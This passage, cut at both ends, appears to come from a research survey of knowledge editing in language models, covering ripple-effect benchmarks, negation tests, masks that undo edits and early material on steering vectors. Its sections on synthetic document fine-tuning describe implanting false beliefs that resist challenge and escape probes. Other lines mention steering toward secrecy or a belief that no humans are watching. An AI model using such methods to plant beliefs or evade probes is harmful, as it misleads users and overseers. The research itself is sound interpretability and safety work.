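| | MEMIT | 98 | 79 | – | 18 | 3 |
| | SAKE | 47 | 63 | – | 13 | 24 |
| | MEGA | 82 | 64 | – | 7 | 25 |

Park and colleagues made 100 edits, one at a time, following the benchmark's standard procedure. They don't name the model for this test, though their main experiments use Llama 3, GPT-J and Qwen 2.5. Their method, SUIT, restricts the activation and the target vector to the parts most relevant to the edit. This improves specificity on CounterFact but makes little difference in this test. MEMIT's score of 13.1 on aliases is suspiciously low, since other groups report between 61 and 79 per cent on Llama models. The gap between MEMIT and AlphaEdit in this test may therefore come from the set-up.

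The zeros are more reliable, because Cao and colleagues found much the same on 120 edits. With ROME and MEMIT, Composition II never rose above 4 per cent on Llama 2 and was 0 on GPT-2 XL. A likely explanation is that the model identifies the founder of Paisley Park Records as Prince only after the edited layer, or at a token whose activation doesn't resemble the one used for the edit.

SAKE and MEGA steer activations instead of changing weights, SAKE in the last layer and MEGA in a range of middle and late layers. Both do better on Composition II, scoring 35 and 45 per cent respectively on GPT-2 XL, but fewer of their edits succeed. A separate detector also decides whether a prompt falls within an edit's scope, so consequences may be recognised partly outside the model.

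### Methods that include the consequences

Several newer methods directly target facts related to the edited one. Their higher scores are harder to interpret because the consequences being tested may no longer be unseen.

In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) edit a fact's logical consequences along with the fact itself. They search the Wikidata database for rules linking the relations that RippleEdits uses, such as a person's mother being the father's spouse, and ask a language model which of these rules hold generally. In their example, when someone changes Alice's father to Carol, the system queries the model for Carol's spouse and makes that person Alice's mother. With MEMIT on Llama 3, this raised logical generalisation from 18.6 to 58.7 per cent. The combined score for the two kinds of composition rose only from 34.3 to 37.4, although it rose more with other editing methods.

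*ChainEdit*'s logical-generalisation score is weak evidence that changing one fact changes the facts that follow from it. For many of the questions, the system has already written the answer into the weights as a second edit, so those questions are not unseen inputs as defined here. *ChainEdit* may still be a good way to keep a model up to date.

The same caution applies to *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (June 2026). Its method, JNO, plans the edits to a fact and its neighbours together. It discourages setting very different targets for facts with similar activations, and making large changes near facts that should stay the same. If the planned targets look unlikely to produce the right answers, JNO does not make the edit. On Llama 3, JNO scored 72.1 per cent on logical generalisation, compared with 60.5 for AlphaEdit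 and 58.3 for MEMIT.

Those baselines score far above AlphaEdit's 21.0 in Park and colleagues' test and MEMIT's 18.6 in Dong and colleagues' test. The main reason is probably that every method in the JNO comparison, including the baselines, also edits the constructed neighbouring facts. The comparison is fair among those methods, but it doesn't measure how far a single edit spreads.

Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) take a third approach in *PropMEND*. They compute the gradient for training the model on a new fact, then use a second network to modify that gradient before updating the model's weights. They train this second network on other facts, so that the edited model correctly answers questions about the consequences of those facts. The test facts are therefore new to the second network, but it may have seen the same kinds of consequence in training.

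In 31.9 per cent of the RippleEdits questions that test whether an edit spreads to related facts, the text of the edit contains the answer, so a model can answer correctly by repeating it. On the remaining questions, PropMEND scored 22.4 per cent, MEMIT 12.7 per cent and the unedited model 9.2 per cent.

Liu and colleagues invented people and companies and linked them to familiar things, so that they could control what was new. For example, one text says that Adam Jacobson was born in the US, and the model is then asked for the currency of the country where he was born. They kept some familiar entities, such as countries, and some relations, such as currency, out of the second network's training. The table shows the percentage of questions that a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters answered correctly. The last column uses a larger second network and 30,000 training examples instead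 of 4,000.

| Entities and relations | Unedited | Fact in the prompt | MEMIT | PropMEND | PropMEND, scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both familiar | 8.0 | 63.1 | 16.0 | 64.0 | 98.5 |
| New entities | 6.8 | 59.4 | 16.1 | 34.7 | 42.2 |
| New relations | 10.5 | 58.6 | 13.9 | 33.3 | 42.9 |
| Both new | 9.1 | 51.9 | 9.6 | 17.7 | 17.8 |

Scaling up PropMEND nearly solved the questions about familiar entities and relations but did not improve its score on the hardest questions. Training on the consequences of edits was essential. When Liu and colleagues trained a smaller version on paraphrases instead, its score on familiar entities and relations fell from 56.7 to 10.6 per cent. The method seems to learn how to propagate particular relations, with only limited transfer to others, which the results on familiar questions alone would not show.

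### When the model could not have answered anyway

An edited model may fail to draw an inference from the edited fact because the edit was superficial, or because the model can't draw that kind of inference from any fact. Liu and colleagues note that earlier work found one such weakness, the "reversal curse", in which models can learn "A is B" without learning "B is A". Meng and colleagues expected edits made with ROME to have the same limitation, and say that changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and its reverse requires two edits. A model that names Carminowe as Prince's sibling but not Prince as Carminowe's may therefore be treating the edited fact much as it treats facts from training.

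For comparison, Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in a prompt beginning "Imagine that". Across the three parts of RippleEdits, GPT-3 prompted this way scored 65.6 to 91.3 per cent on Composition II but only 31.0 to 69.0 per cent on logical generalisation. In a sample of its logical-generalisation responses, about half were refusals to answer. AlphaEdit's 0 per cent on Composition II is therefore stronger evidence against it than its 21 per cent on logical generalisation, even allowing for the difference in models.

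Cao and colleagues also tested editing through the prompt. It succeeded on over 90 per cent of the edits themselves, but scored no more than 5 per cent on aliases and 0 on Composition II. The prompted edits evidently failed to carry over to other wordings, so the Composition II score is weak evidence about whether the models could combine the facts.

In RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues count only successful edits and discard questions that depend on facts the unedited model doesn't know. For GPT-J, this left about a third of the questions on recent and randomly chosen facts, and 76 per cent of those on popular subjects. The filter removes failures due to missing knowledge, but a model may know the facts a question depends on and still be unable to combine them. The filter also gives each model a different set of questions. Liu and colleagues leave it out when they use RippleEdits, so every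 method gets the same questions, but some failures are then due to facts the model never knew.

*ChainEdit* addresses a related problem, which is that a model may use an edited fact correctly and still answer wrongly because it has another fact wrong. For example, an edit might change someone's university, and a question might then ask which city they studied in. The model will get this wrong if it puts the new university in the wrong city. Dong and colleagues therefore made three versions of the test. One drops questions that need facts the model doesn't have, one marks answers against the model's own version of those facts, and one supplies the missing fact in the prompt.

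Liu and colleagues' test with invented people separates these causes most clearly. The unedited Qwen model correctly answered 87 to 91 per cent of the simple questions, such as what currency the United States uses. With the new fact in the prompt, it answered 52 to 63 per cent of the questions that required combining facts, so it often fails to combine facts even when it has them. But after MEMIT edits, it never scored above 16.1 per cent on those questions, and this general weakness doesn't explain the gap of more than 40 points.

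That gap also appears outside MEMIT-style edits. When Liu and colleagues trained all the weights on the new text, the model scored between 9.6 and 12.0 per cent on the combined questions. Two separate questions are whether training on many documents about a fact works better and how edited models handle negation and true-or-false questions.

### When it is unclear what should follow

Some questions have no clear right answer after an edit, as with Darrieux's birthplace. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that this is often the case. Researchers have treated model editing as a case of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how to change a set of beliefs consistently in response to new information. Hase and colleagues list twelve problems with this approach. One is that researchers want to be able to make any edit, although some edits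 have many consequences that nobody knows. Another is that earlier work edited claims too vague to have definite consequences, such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck". They also question whether language models have beliefs that can be edited at all.

RippleEdits illustrates the first problem. For many of its edits, Cohen and colleagues replaced the true answer with a random one of the same type. One of these edits makes Bill Gates the husband of Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina, a sixteenth-century Italian noblewoman. It is unclear whether Gates should now have lived in the sixteenth century or Malaspina in the twentieth.

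Even the Prince edit is ambiguous. Cohen and colleagues use his mother as an example of a fact that a new sibling should not change. But in explaining how they generate questions about logical consequences, they give a rule that siblings have the same mother, which would make Carminowe's mother Prince's mother too. Dong and colleagues describe the same difficulty with fathers. If Alice and Carol become siblings, either could take the other's father. *ChainEdit* can represent both outcomes, but someone still has to choose which one the edit should produce.

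This makes low scores on logical generalisation harder to interpret, but it doesn't explain the failures on Composition II. If Carminowe is Prince's sibling and Prince founded Paisley Park Records, then Carminowe is a sibling of the label's founder, whoever their mother is. This assumes only that the edit doesn't change who founded the label.

Researchers can also choose edits whose consequences are clear. Hase and colleagues propose a partly synthetic setting for testing edits more formally. Liu and colleagues' invented people serve a similar purpose. The model has learned nothing else that conflicts with one of them, Adam Jacobson, being born in the United States, so the question of which currency his birthplace uses has one right answer.

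## Does an edited model use the new fact or only repeat it?

Questions about an edit's consequences are hard to score when it is unclear what should follow from the edit. A simpler test is to ask about the edited fact itself, but in a way that makes repeating the new answer either wrong or not enough. Models given the Darrieux edit failed such a test because they wrote "English" after "is not" as well as after "is".

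### Adding "not" to the question

Liu and colleagues ran this test on nine methods that, like MEMIT, locate a few layers and rewrite them. They edited Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), making 2,000 edits from each of four datasets in batches of 100. The datasets were *MQuAKE*, two collections of false statements called Multi-CounterFact and Wiki-CounterFact, and ZsRE, a set of questions with short factual answers. As in the Darrieux example, they used both a plain and a negated version of each edit and each query.

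The table shows what percentage of the models' answers exactly matched the edited answer after MEMIT edits. The last column comes from a second test, in which the model judges whether the edited statement is true.

| Model and dataset | Plain edit, plain query | Plain edit, negated query | Negated edit, plain query | Negated edit, negated query | Statement judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 | 97.8 | 64.6 |
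| Llama, ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 | 94.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama, *MQuAKE* | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 | 95.6 | 32.8 |
| Llama, Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 | 73.7 | 60.9 |
| Qwen, Multi-CounterFact | 93.4 | 72.2 | 74.4 | 84.9 | 37.3 |
| Qwen, ZsRE | 96.5 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 92.8 | 48.8 |
| Qwen, *MQuAKE* | 69.9 | 45.6 | 43.9 | 43.0 | 14.9 |
| Qwen, Wiki-CounterFact | 58.0 | 14.8 | 39.4 | 43.6 | 13.6 |

On Multi-CounterFact, Llama gives the edited answer to 98.2 per cent of plain queries and 69.4 per cent of negated ones, where it is wrong. With the other eight methods, the figure for negated queries is between 66.9 and 76.7 per cent. Because the name comes before "not", the edited layers produce the same altered vector as in the plain sentence, and only later processing could take "not" into account. A negated edit can likewise succeed with a vector that makes "English" more likely in any sentence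 about Darrieux.

Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets, but Wiki-CounterFact is an exception. On its negated queries, no method made Llama write the edited answer more than 8.2 per cent of the time, or Qwen more than 14.8 per cent. These low rates are only partly reassuring, because the models may not have written the old answer either. The old answer is the correct one for a negated query, since an edit that replaces "French" makes "is not French" true. Yet on a looser measure, which only compares the probabilities of the two answers, the edited answer was more probable than the old one for 80.3 per cent of Llama's negated queries after editing with MEMIT.

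These scores count against the edits only if the unedited models handle negation better. Liu and colleagues don't report how often those models write "English" after "is not", which would be correct before the edit, or how often they write "French". If the unedited Llama says that Darrieux's mother tongue is not French about 70 per cent of the time, then Llama handles the edited fact much as it handles facts from training, and the weakness lies in Llama rather than in MEMIT.

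### Judging the statement true or false

On Multi-CounterFact, Qwen edited with MEMIT produces the new answer 93.4 per cent of the time, but its accuracy at endorsing that answer is 37.3 per cent. Llama does better, and AlphaEdit gets its best result with that model, at 76.5 per cent.

Liu and colleagues regard the two tasks as about equally difficult, so they attribute the gap to the edits. This time they did question the unedited models, but only to filter the statements. They dropped those that the unedited model didn't answer with "true" or "false" and those that the model called true both before and after the edit. A statement that the model called true before the edit and false afterwards apparently stayed in and counted as a failure. How much this lowers the scores depends on how many false statements the unedited models accepted.

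The test also uses only statements to which the right answer is "true". A model that called everything true would therefore score 100 per cent, and a model inclined to answer "false" would score badly even if the edit had worked. One result looks like a bias towards "true". After edits with EMMET, a relative of MEMIT, Qwen wrote the edited answer for only 38.2 per cent of *MQuAKE* queries but called 74.1 per cent of the edited statements true. Including false statements about the same people would separate such a bias from knowledge. Even so, MEMIT's drop of 56 points with Qwen is large, and scores fell for most methods on most datasets.

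### Choosing between the old answer and the new one

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests edited models with a multiple-choice question that offers both the model's original answer and the edited one. Surface compliance is the paper's term for when an edited model writes the new answer to an open question but doesn't choose it from the list. For example, the unedited model places Superman in the universe of the New Gods, and an edit changes this to the DC Universe. The edited model then writes "DC Universe" but still selects "New Gods". The edit here corrects a mistake, whereas most tests in this area replace a true answer with a false one.

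Gu and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on 1,000 questions from ZsRE with three editors, AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit. The last two calculate weight changes differently and spread them over more layers. The researchers also placed short passages before the question that supported the old answer, the new answer or a third answer, or were irrelevant. The table shows how often each model wrote or chose the new answer, as a percentage.

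| Model | Writes it | Chooses it, no passage | Passage for old answer | Passage for new answer | Passage for third answer | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1 | 33.7 | 14.0 | 88.5 | 31.5 | 17.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 | 5.9 | 93.5 | 53.6 | 69.4 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 | 15.9 | 89.1 | 36.6 | 21.9 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 88.9 | 30.1 | 20.0 |

RLEdit and UltraEdit raise the share of written answers that match the edit by 40 points or more but barely change the model's choices. AlphaEdit changes both by a similar amount. Surface compliance is therefore a serious problem for RLEdit and UltraEdit, but there is little sign of it in AlphaEdit's overall scores. Still, AlphaEdit does poorly with negation and on Composition II in RippleEdits, so choosing the right option shows fairly little about whether a model can use the new fact. The question displays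 the edited answer, and an association between the name and that answer may be enough for the model to choose it.

The row for the unedited model provides a baseline, which the negation test lacks. The unedited model chose the new answer a third of the time, so its written answers and its choices disagree even without an edit.

Gu and colleagues also edited the same facts three times, first to the correct answer, then to a false one and then back. After the third round, the model edited with AlphaEdit chose the correct answer 56.8 per cent of the time, down from 79.4 per cent after the first. With RLEdit, the rate fell from 41.9 to 27.8 per cent. Editing a fact back to an earlier value evidently doesn't restore the model's earlier state.

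### When the old answer comes back

In the table above, a passage supporting the old answer reduces AlphaEdit's score from 79.4 to 5.9 per cent. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of reversal superficial editing. After Llama 3 is edited to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as US president, it completes "The President of the United States is" correctly. If the prompt begins with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?", the model returns to the old answer, Biden.

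Xie and colleagues used three kinds of opening: a question like this one, the old answer repeated, and the Wikipedia summary of the old answer. After edits with AlphaEdit, the question brought back the old answer in 34.5 per cent of cases, repetition in 68.2 and the summary in 72.5. For ROME, the figures were 38.4, 61.7 and 55.0. They built the test from cases in which an opening had already restored an old answer, so these rates don't apply to edits in general.

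To find the cause, they ran an interchange intervention, copying states from a run on the prompt with the opening added into a run on the ordinary prompt. Copying the state at the name's last token in early layers made the new answer less likely. Copying the state at the prompt's final token in later layers made the old answer more likely than the new one, and they traced this effect to particular attention heads that bring the old answer to the final token.

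All three openings mention the old answer, however, so a model might return to it because the edit left it in place or because the prompt suggested it. In Gu and colleagues' unedited model, a passage supporting the other answer raised the rate at which the model chose that answer from 33.7 to 88.5 per cent, even though it contradicted what the model had learned in training. Since contrary text can also override facts learned in training, returning to the old answer after such an opening is weak evidence that an edit was shallow. A fair test would compare edited facts with equally familiar unedited ones after the same openings.

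### One mask that undoes many edits

Removing part of the edited weights, without adding anything to the prompt, gives better evidence that the old answer survives. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a mask that sets selected entries of an edited weight matrix to zero. They applied the same mask to 3,000 separate ROME edits, such as one that changes Marie Curie's discovery from radium to krypton. They trained the mask to make the original answer more probable than the edited one, remove few weights and keep the model's other outputs close to those of the unedited model.

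When tested on 1,700 edits to other facts, the mask restored the original answer's lead in 82 per cent of them for GPT-2 XL, 79 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and 68 per cent for Qwen2.5. Masks trained on MEMIT edits succeeded on 70 to 78 per cent of unseen edits. The masks removed 4.5 to 15.3 per cent of the weights in one edited layer. Without retraining, the ROME mask also reversed 77 per cent of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59 per cent in Llama for relations absent from its training, such as profession instead of birthplace.

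A stricter measure is whether the masked model's most likely answer matches the unedited model's. It did for between 60 and 78 per cent of unseen edits. The mask was not trained on these facts, so it couldn't have supplied the answers. They must still have been available somewhere in the model.

Holmov and colleagues explain this as suppression. In GPT-2 XL, ROME makes the edited layer's contribution to the new answer about 35 times larger than normal, and attention in later layers relies heavily on this signal. Later MLPs still process the original fact much as before. The mask removes the excess attention. When Holmov and colleagues kept the mask in place while making new edits, the edits' success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent, which they take to mean that edits need this mechanism. This conclusion would be more convincing if a random mask of the same size reduced success less, because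 any damage to a layer might make it harder to edit.

The old fact survives partly by design. ROME changes only one matrix, so whatever the other layers contribute about Curie and radium remains. A surviving old fact also doesn't rule out a new belief, since someone who learns that a country has a new president doesn't forget the previous one. The evidence against the edit comes from combining the old fact's survival with the ripple-effect results. If later layers still process the original fact, and questions that reach the fact by another route still fail to produce the new answer, the edit has probably overridden one route to the old value without changing the value that the rest of the model uses.

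### Training on documents that assume the fact

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) tries to avoid this by teaching the fact in many contexts. Slocum and colleagues start by describing a world in which the fact is true. A language model uses this description to come up with types of document, such as news articles and textbook chapters, and then ideas for individual documents. It then writes the documents and revises each one once. The researchers fine-tune the target model on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

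They compared SDF with two other methods on 24 false facts, using Llama 3.3 70B. One method was a system prompt, the most effective of 20 written to persuade the model. The other was AlphaEdit, with the description split into single-sentence edits. The most plausible facts were events after the model's training data ends, which nothing in that data contradicts. Then came false accounts of earlier events and subtle technical errors, such as the claim that children dream in black and white, and finally flagrant falsehoods, such as an inverse cube law of gravity.

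They measure belief depth, the extent to which an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. Its three parts are generality, robustness and internal representation. To test generality, they gave the model practical tasks, asked about direct implications, and asked for rough estimates that depend on the fact only indirectly. For the cake example, the questions covered code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. A second language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and unclear responses didn't count.

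Prompting and SDF both did well on all three kinds of question, except that flagrant falsehoods had less effect on the practical tasks. AlphaEdit did poorly on all three. It is designed to link a short subject to a short object, and many of the sentences were long, so the test didn't quite suit it. But Slocum and colleagues looked for the best way to phrase the edits, and making more edits for each claim didn't consistently improve the results.

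SDF's advantage comes largely from the variety of its documents. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the description answered direct questions about the fact almost as well as one trained on 40,000 varied documents. It did much worse on questions about implications and estimates, a difference that tests on new wordings alone would have missed.

The same variety makes it harder to say which test questions are unseen. The description behind the documents includes some of the fact's implications, so 40,000 documents about hot ovens may well mention bakery safety. The coding tasks are at least new in format. For opinions, *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's attitude in direct answers but not its behaviour on practical tasks. Training on political conversations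 did affect behaviour on such tasks. SDF's success with cakes and gravity may therefore not extend to beliefs meant to change what a model values.

### Challenging the model

When someone questioned the implanted fact, prompted models often gave it up, while SDF models mostly kept it. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked them to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against them over four turns. SDF models sometimes tried to persuade their opponent by citing details from the invented world.

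Obvious falsehoods were the main exception. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could recognise it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Under the definition of a concept used here, that edit is a partial success at best, because the variable that controls the calculations doesn't control the criticism. Plausibility, measured as the probability that the unedited model gives to the false option in a multiple-choice question, explains about 60 per cent of the variation between facts on most of the measures.

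Slocum and colleagues varied how long Qwen3 32B reasoned, up to about 1,200 tokens, and found that longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce its belief in the implanted facts. The model switched between the implanted fact and the true one while reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. It might mention that 350°F is common advice and still settle on 450°F. The researchers point out that current models may not have learned to question their own beliefs, in which case this test would be a weak measure of how deep the beliefs are.

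A clear warning that the documents were false didn't stop the model from believing them either, except when the falsehoods were flagrant. Training on conversations with an instruction to pretend that the fact was true did prevent the belief. Once the researchers removed the instruction, the model no longer acted on the fact. Training that produces the right answers can evidently teach a model either to believe a fact or to play a role, depending on how the examples present the fact.

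### What probes find inside the model

A model might act on a fact and still represent it as false. To check this, Slocum and colleagues trained linear probes to tell true from false statements about unrelated general knowledge, then applied them to the implanted facts. For most facts, the probes classified the implanted version as true and the real version as false, whether the fact was implanted by prompting or by SDF. Since prompted models readily abandon the same facts, passing this test does not show that a model's belief is robust.

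Researchers also ran a stricter version of the test, looking for any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They then trained a probe repeatedly, leaving out a different topic each time. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods in the omitted topics, but it failed on all the events after the model's training data ended and on three of the five false accounts of earlier events.

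Including implanted true facts prevents the probe from succeeding just by recognising synthetic training, but it doesn't remove every surface cue. Slocum and colleagues found that the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text, and that part of the probe responded to how normal a statement seemed. The probe may therefore detect something odd about the documents rather than the model's disbelief. Even if the probe finds no difference, a non-linear one could still exist.

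Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used another method to look for disbelief. At each generated token, they translated activations from the middle of the network into words and counted words like "false" and "mistaken". An SDF model's activations produced few such words for its own implanted fact but many for false facts it hadn't been trained on. The comparison with other false facts is useful because the training might have made the model less sceptical about everything.

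They mainly wanted to replace separate SDF runs with one model that believes any fact placed in a tagged part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3 8B on documents about thousands of facts, with each document preceded by the fact it was about, and tested the model on new facts. A response counted as belief only if it relied on the fact without citing the prompt. On simple questions, the rate of belief rose from 9 per cent in the original model to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts. When challenged, the model also abandoned its beliefs more easily than models trained with ordinary SDF.

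They then rewarded the model for acting on facts without mentioning the prompt. This raised its scores to SDF's level on some tests, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that the scores are harder to trust because the training targeted almost the same thing the tests measure.

### Traces of narrow training

SDF can also make a fact too prominent. Slocum and colleagues taught a model that the drug Relyvrio had excellent trial results and unanimous support from regulators' advisers. A model trained on documents making these claims brought up Relyvrio when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. Minder and others had earlier found similar traces after other kinds of narrow fine-tuning.

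The traces are visible in the activations even on unrelated text. Slocum and colleagues ran a small Qwen3 model on 2,000 samples of web text before and after SDF and averaged the difference in its activations. Many of the words they decoded from this average concerned the implanted fact. Adding more of the average difference to the trained model's activations made it write text like the synthetic documents. So one effect of SDF is a tendency towards the topic whatever the input.

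This is a failure of specificity, and it could also inflate SDF's results on generality, because a model that mentions 450°F at every opportunity will mention it when estimating a bakery's budget. To reduce the effect, Slocum and colleagues mixed in web text and began every synthetic document with a tag that the model didn't learn to produce, so that the model could associate the documents' focus on the fact with the tag. Both measures made the fact much less prominent but had little effect on the depth of belief, so prominence can't account for most of the generality. The final models still mentioned the topic somewhat more often than the original model did.

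Besides making a model mention the topic too often, an edit can weaken its ability to tell real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger found this in models trained with SDF on a single false fact, even though the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics had hardly changed. They asked the models whether different things were real or fictional. These included real entities, famous fictional ones such as Hogwarts, and names the researchers had made up, such as the Ondari River.

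## Do steering vectors work on prompts unlike those they were built from?

A steering vector usually targets a disposition, such as readiness to refuse, rather than a single fact. Researchers build it from a few hundred examples and then apply it to whatever prompts users send, almost all of which are unseen inputs. But early tests mostly used new questions in the same format as those examples.

### How researchers build a vector

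The most common recipe, contrastive activation addition, starts from multiple-choice questions. In an example from Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, the model must say whether it would make a statement about working better in secret, with the options "(A): No" and "(B): Yes". The researcher runs the model on the question followed by the letter of the answer that shows the trait, here B, and again with the other letter. The vector is the average difference between the activations at the two letters:

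$$v=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y_+,y_-)\in D}\big[a(x,y_+)-a(x,y_-)\big]$$

where $a(x,y)$ is the activation at answer letter $y$ after question $x$. Anything that varies independently of the trait should average out.

The researcher then chooses a strength $\alpha$ and a layer, usually by trying every layer on a validation set. Tan and colleagues chose layer 13 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and varied the strength from −1.5 to 1.5, where negative values push against the trait. Too strong a push makes the text incoherent.

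Removing a direction is a different operation from adding one. If $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length 1, removal changes the state to

$$h'=h-(\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r$$

Take $\hat r=(1,0)$ and two states, (3,1) and (0,1). Adding $2\hat r$ gives (5,1) and (2,1), which are as far apart as before. Removing $\hat r$ gives (0,1) in both cases. Adding therefore pushes every input equally, while removal erases the differences between inputs along that direction and leaves a state alone if it had no component there. Adding tests whether the direction is enough to produce a behaviour, and removal tests whether the model needs it. (Some researchers also remove a direction during fine-tuning, so that the training can't make use of it.)

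### How the format gets into the vector

If the answer that shows the trait were always labelled A, the vector would include the difference between the letters "A" and "B". Tan and colleagues therefore randomised the order of the options, which cancels out this difference provided it contributes equally in both orders. With written answers, the vector can similarly include the difference between typical openings such as "Sorry" and "Sure".

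One remedy is to make the two answers as similar as possible. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) uses pairs that share an opening and differ in only a few words, such as "proud" and "grateful". *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) has the model process the same response after each of two contrasting system prompts. The words of the response therefore can't cause the difference between the two runs, but the wording or length of the system prompts still can.

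Researchers can also check a vector by calculating which words it directly makes more likely. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) applies this check to vectors that make a model backtrack while reasoning. A vector from layer 10 did not directly promote words associated with backtracking, but it worked better than vectors from later layers that did. This suggests that the layer-10 vector captures more than a list of words, though it could still promote backtracking words indirectly through later layers.

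*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) shows that a vector can depend strongly on the format of the prompts it was built from. The paper studies function vectors, which are sums of the outputs of the few attention heads that most influence a task. The researchers built antonym vectors from three kinds of prompt and added each vector to a prompt that mixed antonyms with translation into French. Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B gave "sweet" a probability of only 2 per cent and the beginning of the French word for "salty" 49 per cent. The table shows which token's probability rose most with each vector, in percentage points.

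| Prompts used to build the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| English, multiple-choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The French prompts produced a vector for French antonyms ("su" is probably the start of "sucré"), and the multiple-choice prompts produced one that mainly promotes the start of a multiple-choice answer. The concept vectors in the last column come from attention heads whose outputs are similar for the same relation in different formats. They promote the right word every time, but their effect is generally weaker than that of function vectors when the formats match. In this model, the top 20 heads for concept vectors and the top 20 for function vectors did not overlap. So the heads that most control the answer are not the ones that represent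 the relation most independently of format, although a concept as defined here needs both properties.

Smaller changes to the prompt, such as a new template, affect steering less. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), function vectors for simple word tasks in Llama 3.1 8B lost little accuracy when applied to a different template. Accuracy on antonyms was 73.8 per cent within a template and 74.4 across templates, and for capital cities it fell from 66.5 to 63.2. The largest drop was 17.6 points, for translation into Spanish. These figures cover only tasks on which steering already worked within a template, and the model always had to produce a word rather than choose from a list of options.

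### Forty behaviours and many wrong turns

Tan and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of how steering vectors generalise. They used 40 datasets, most of them model-written questions about an assistant's personality, opinions and attitude to risks from AI. They built vectors for Llama 2 and for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 model from 40 per cent of each dataset and kept half for testing. For each question they measured

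$$m=\mathrm{logit}(y_+)-\mathrm{logit}(y_-)$$

where logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities. They define steerability as the slope of $m$ as the strength increases, so a negative slope means that the vector pushes the model the wrong way.

The average effects hid large differences between questions. On some datasets, such as one about willingness to change to a neutral goal, the vector had a similar effect on most questions. On others, including one about preferring immediate rewards, the effects fell into two groups. On several datasets, the vector shifted the model's answers the wrong way on almost half of the questions. The vectors were therefore unreliable even on new questions from the same dataset in the same format.

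Much of the variation depended on which letter, or which of "Yes" and "No", stood for the trait. The vector for changing to a neutral goal worked better when the answer showing the trait was B, while the vector for a model's awareness of being a language model worked better when it was A. Randomising the options had not prevented this. In the extreme case, a vector that only promoted "B" would push half of the questions the right way and half the wrong way, much like the two groups that Tan and colleagues found. On many datasets, however, most of the variation remained unexplained.

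The researchers changed the setting by adding instructions to the system prompt or before the question. For example, they built a vector for believing that no humans are watching under a neutral system prompt, then tested it after telling the model that humans were watching. Datasets that were easy to steer in the original setting tended to be easy to steer in the new one, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Steering was weaker on average after the change, especially in Qwen. Vectors also transferred somewhat better between settings in which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is a drawback because people mostly want steering to produce behaviour that the model doesn't already show.

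Steerability also depended heavily on the behaviour, and the ranking of the datasets was similar in the two models (correlation 0.77). *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of writing the contrasting prompts. All seven worked on average, but each often had the opposite of the intended effect, and none was clearly best. Steering worked better when the individual differences averaged to make the vector pointed in similar directions. If they don't, the average may fit few of the examples.

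In a later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) reports that vectors built from the seven kinds of prompt tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours, even though they pointed in different directions. Braun concludes that a single direction can't represent some behaviours well. A vector may therefore fail because of how the model represents the behaviour, so failure alone isn't evidence that the vector picked up a cue.

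Results are more consistent when researchers average over many questions. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) selected a layer and strength for seven behaviours in four models, then tested the same settings on new questions from the same datasets. The size of the effect on the selection data closely predicted its size on the new questions (rank correlation 0.945). Raj had no counterpart to whole-state patching as a reference, so the study compared the steering vectors with random directions and vectors built from shuffled labels. The steering vectors did much better than both.

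### From answer letters to written answers

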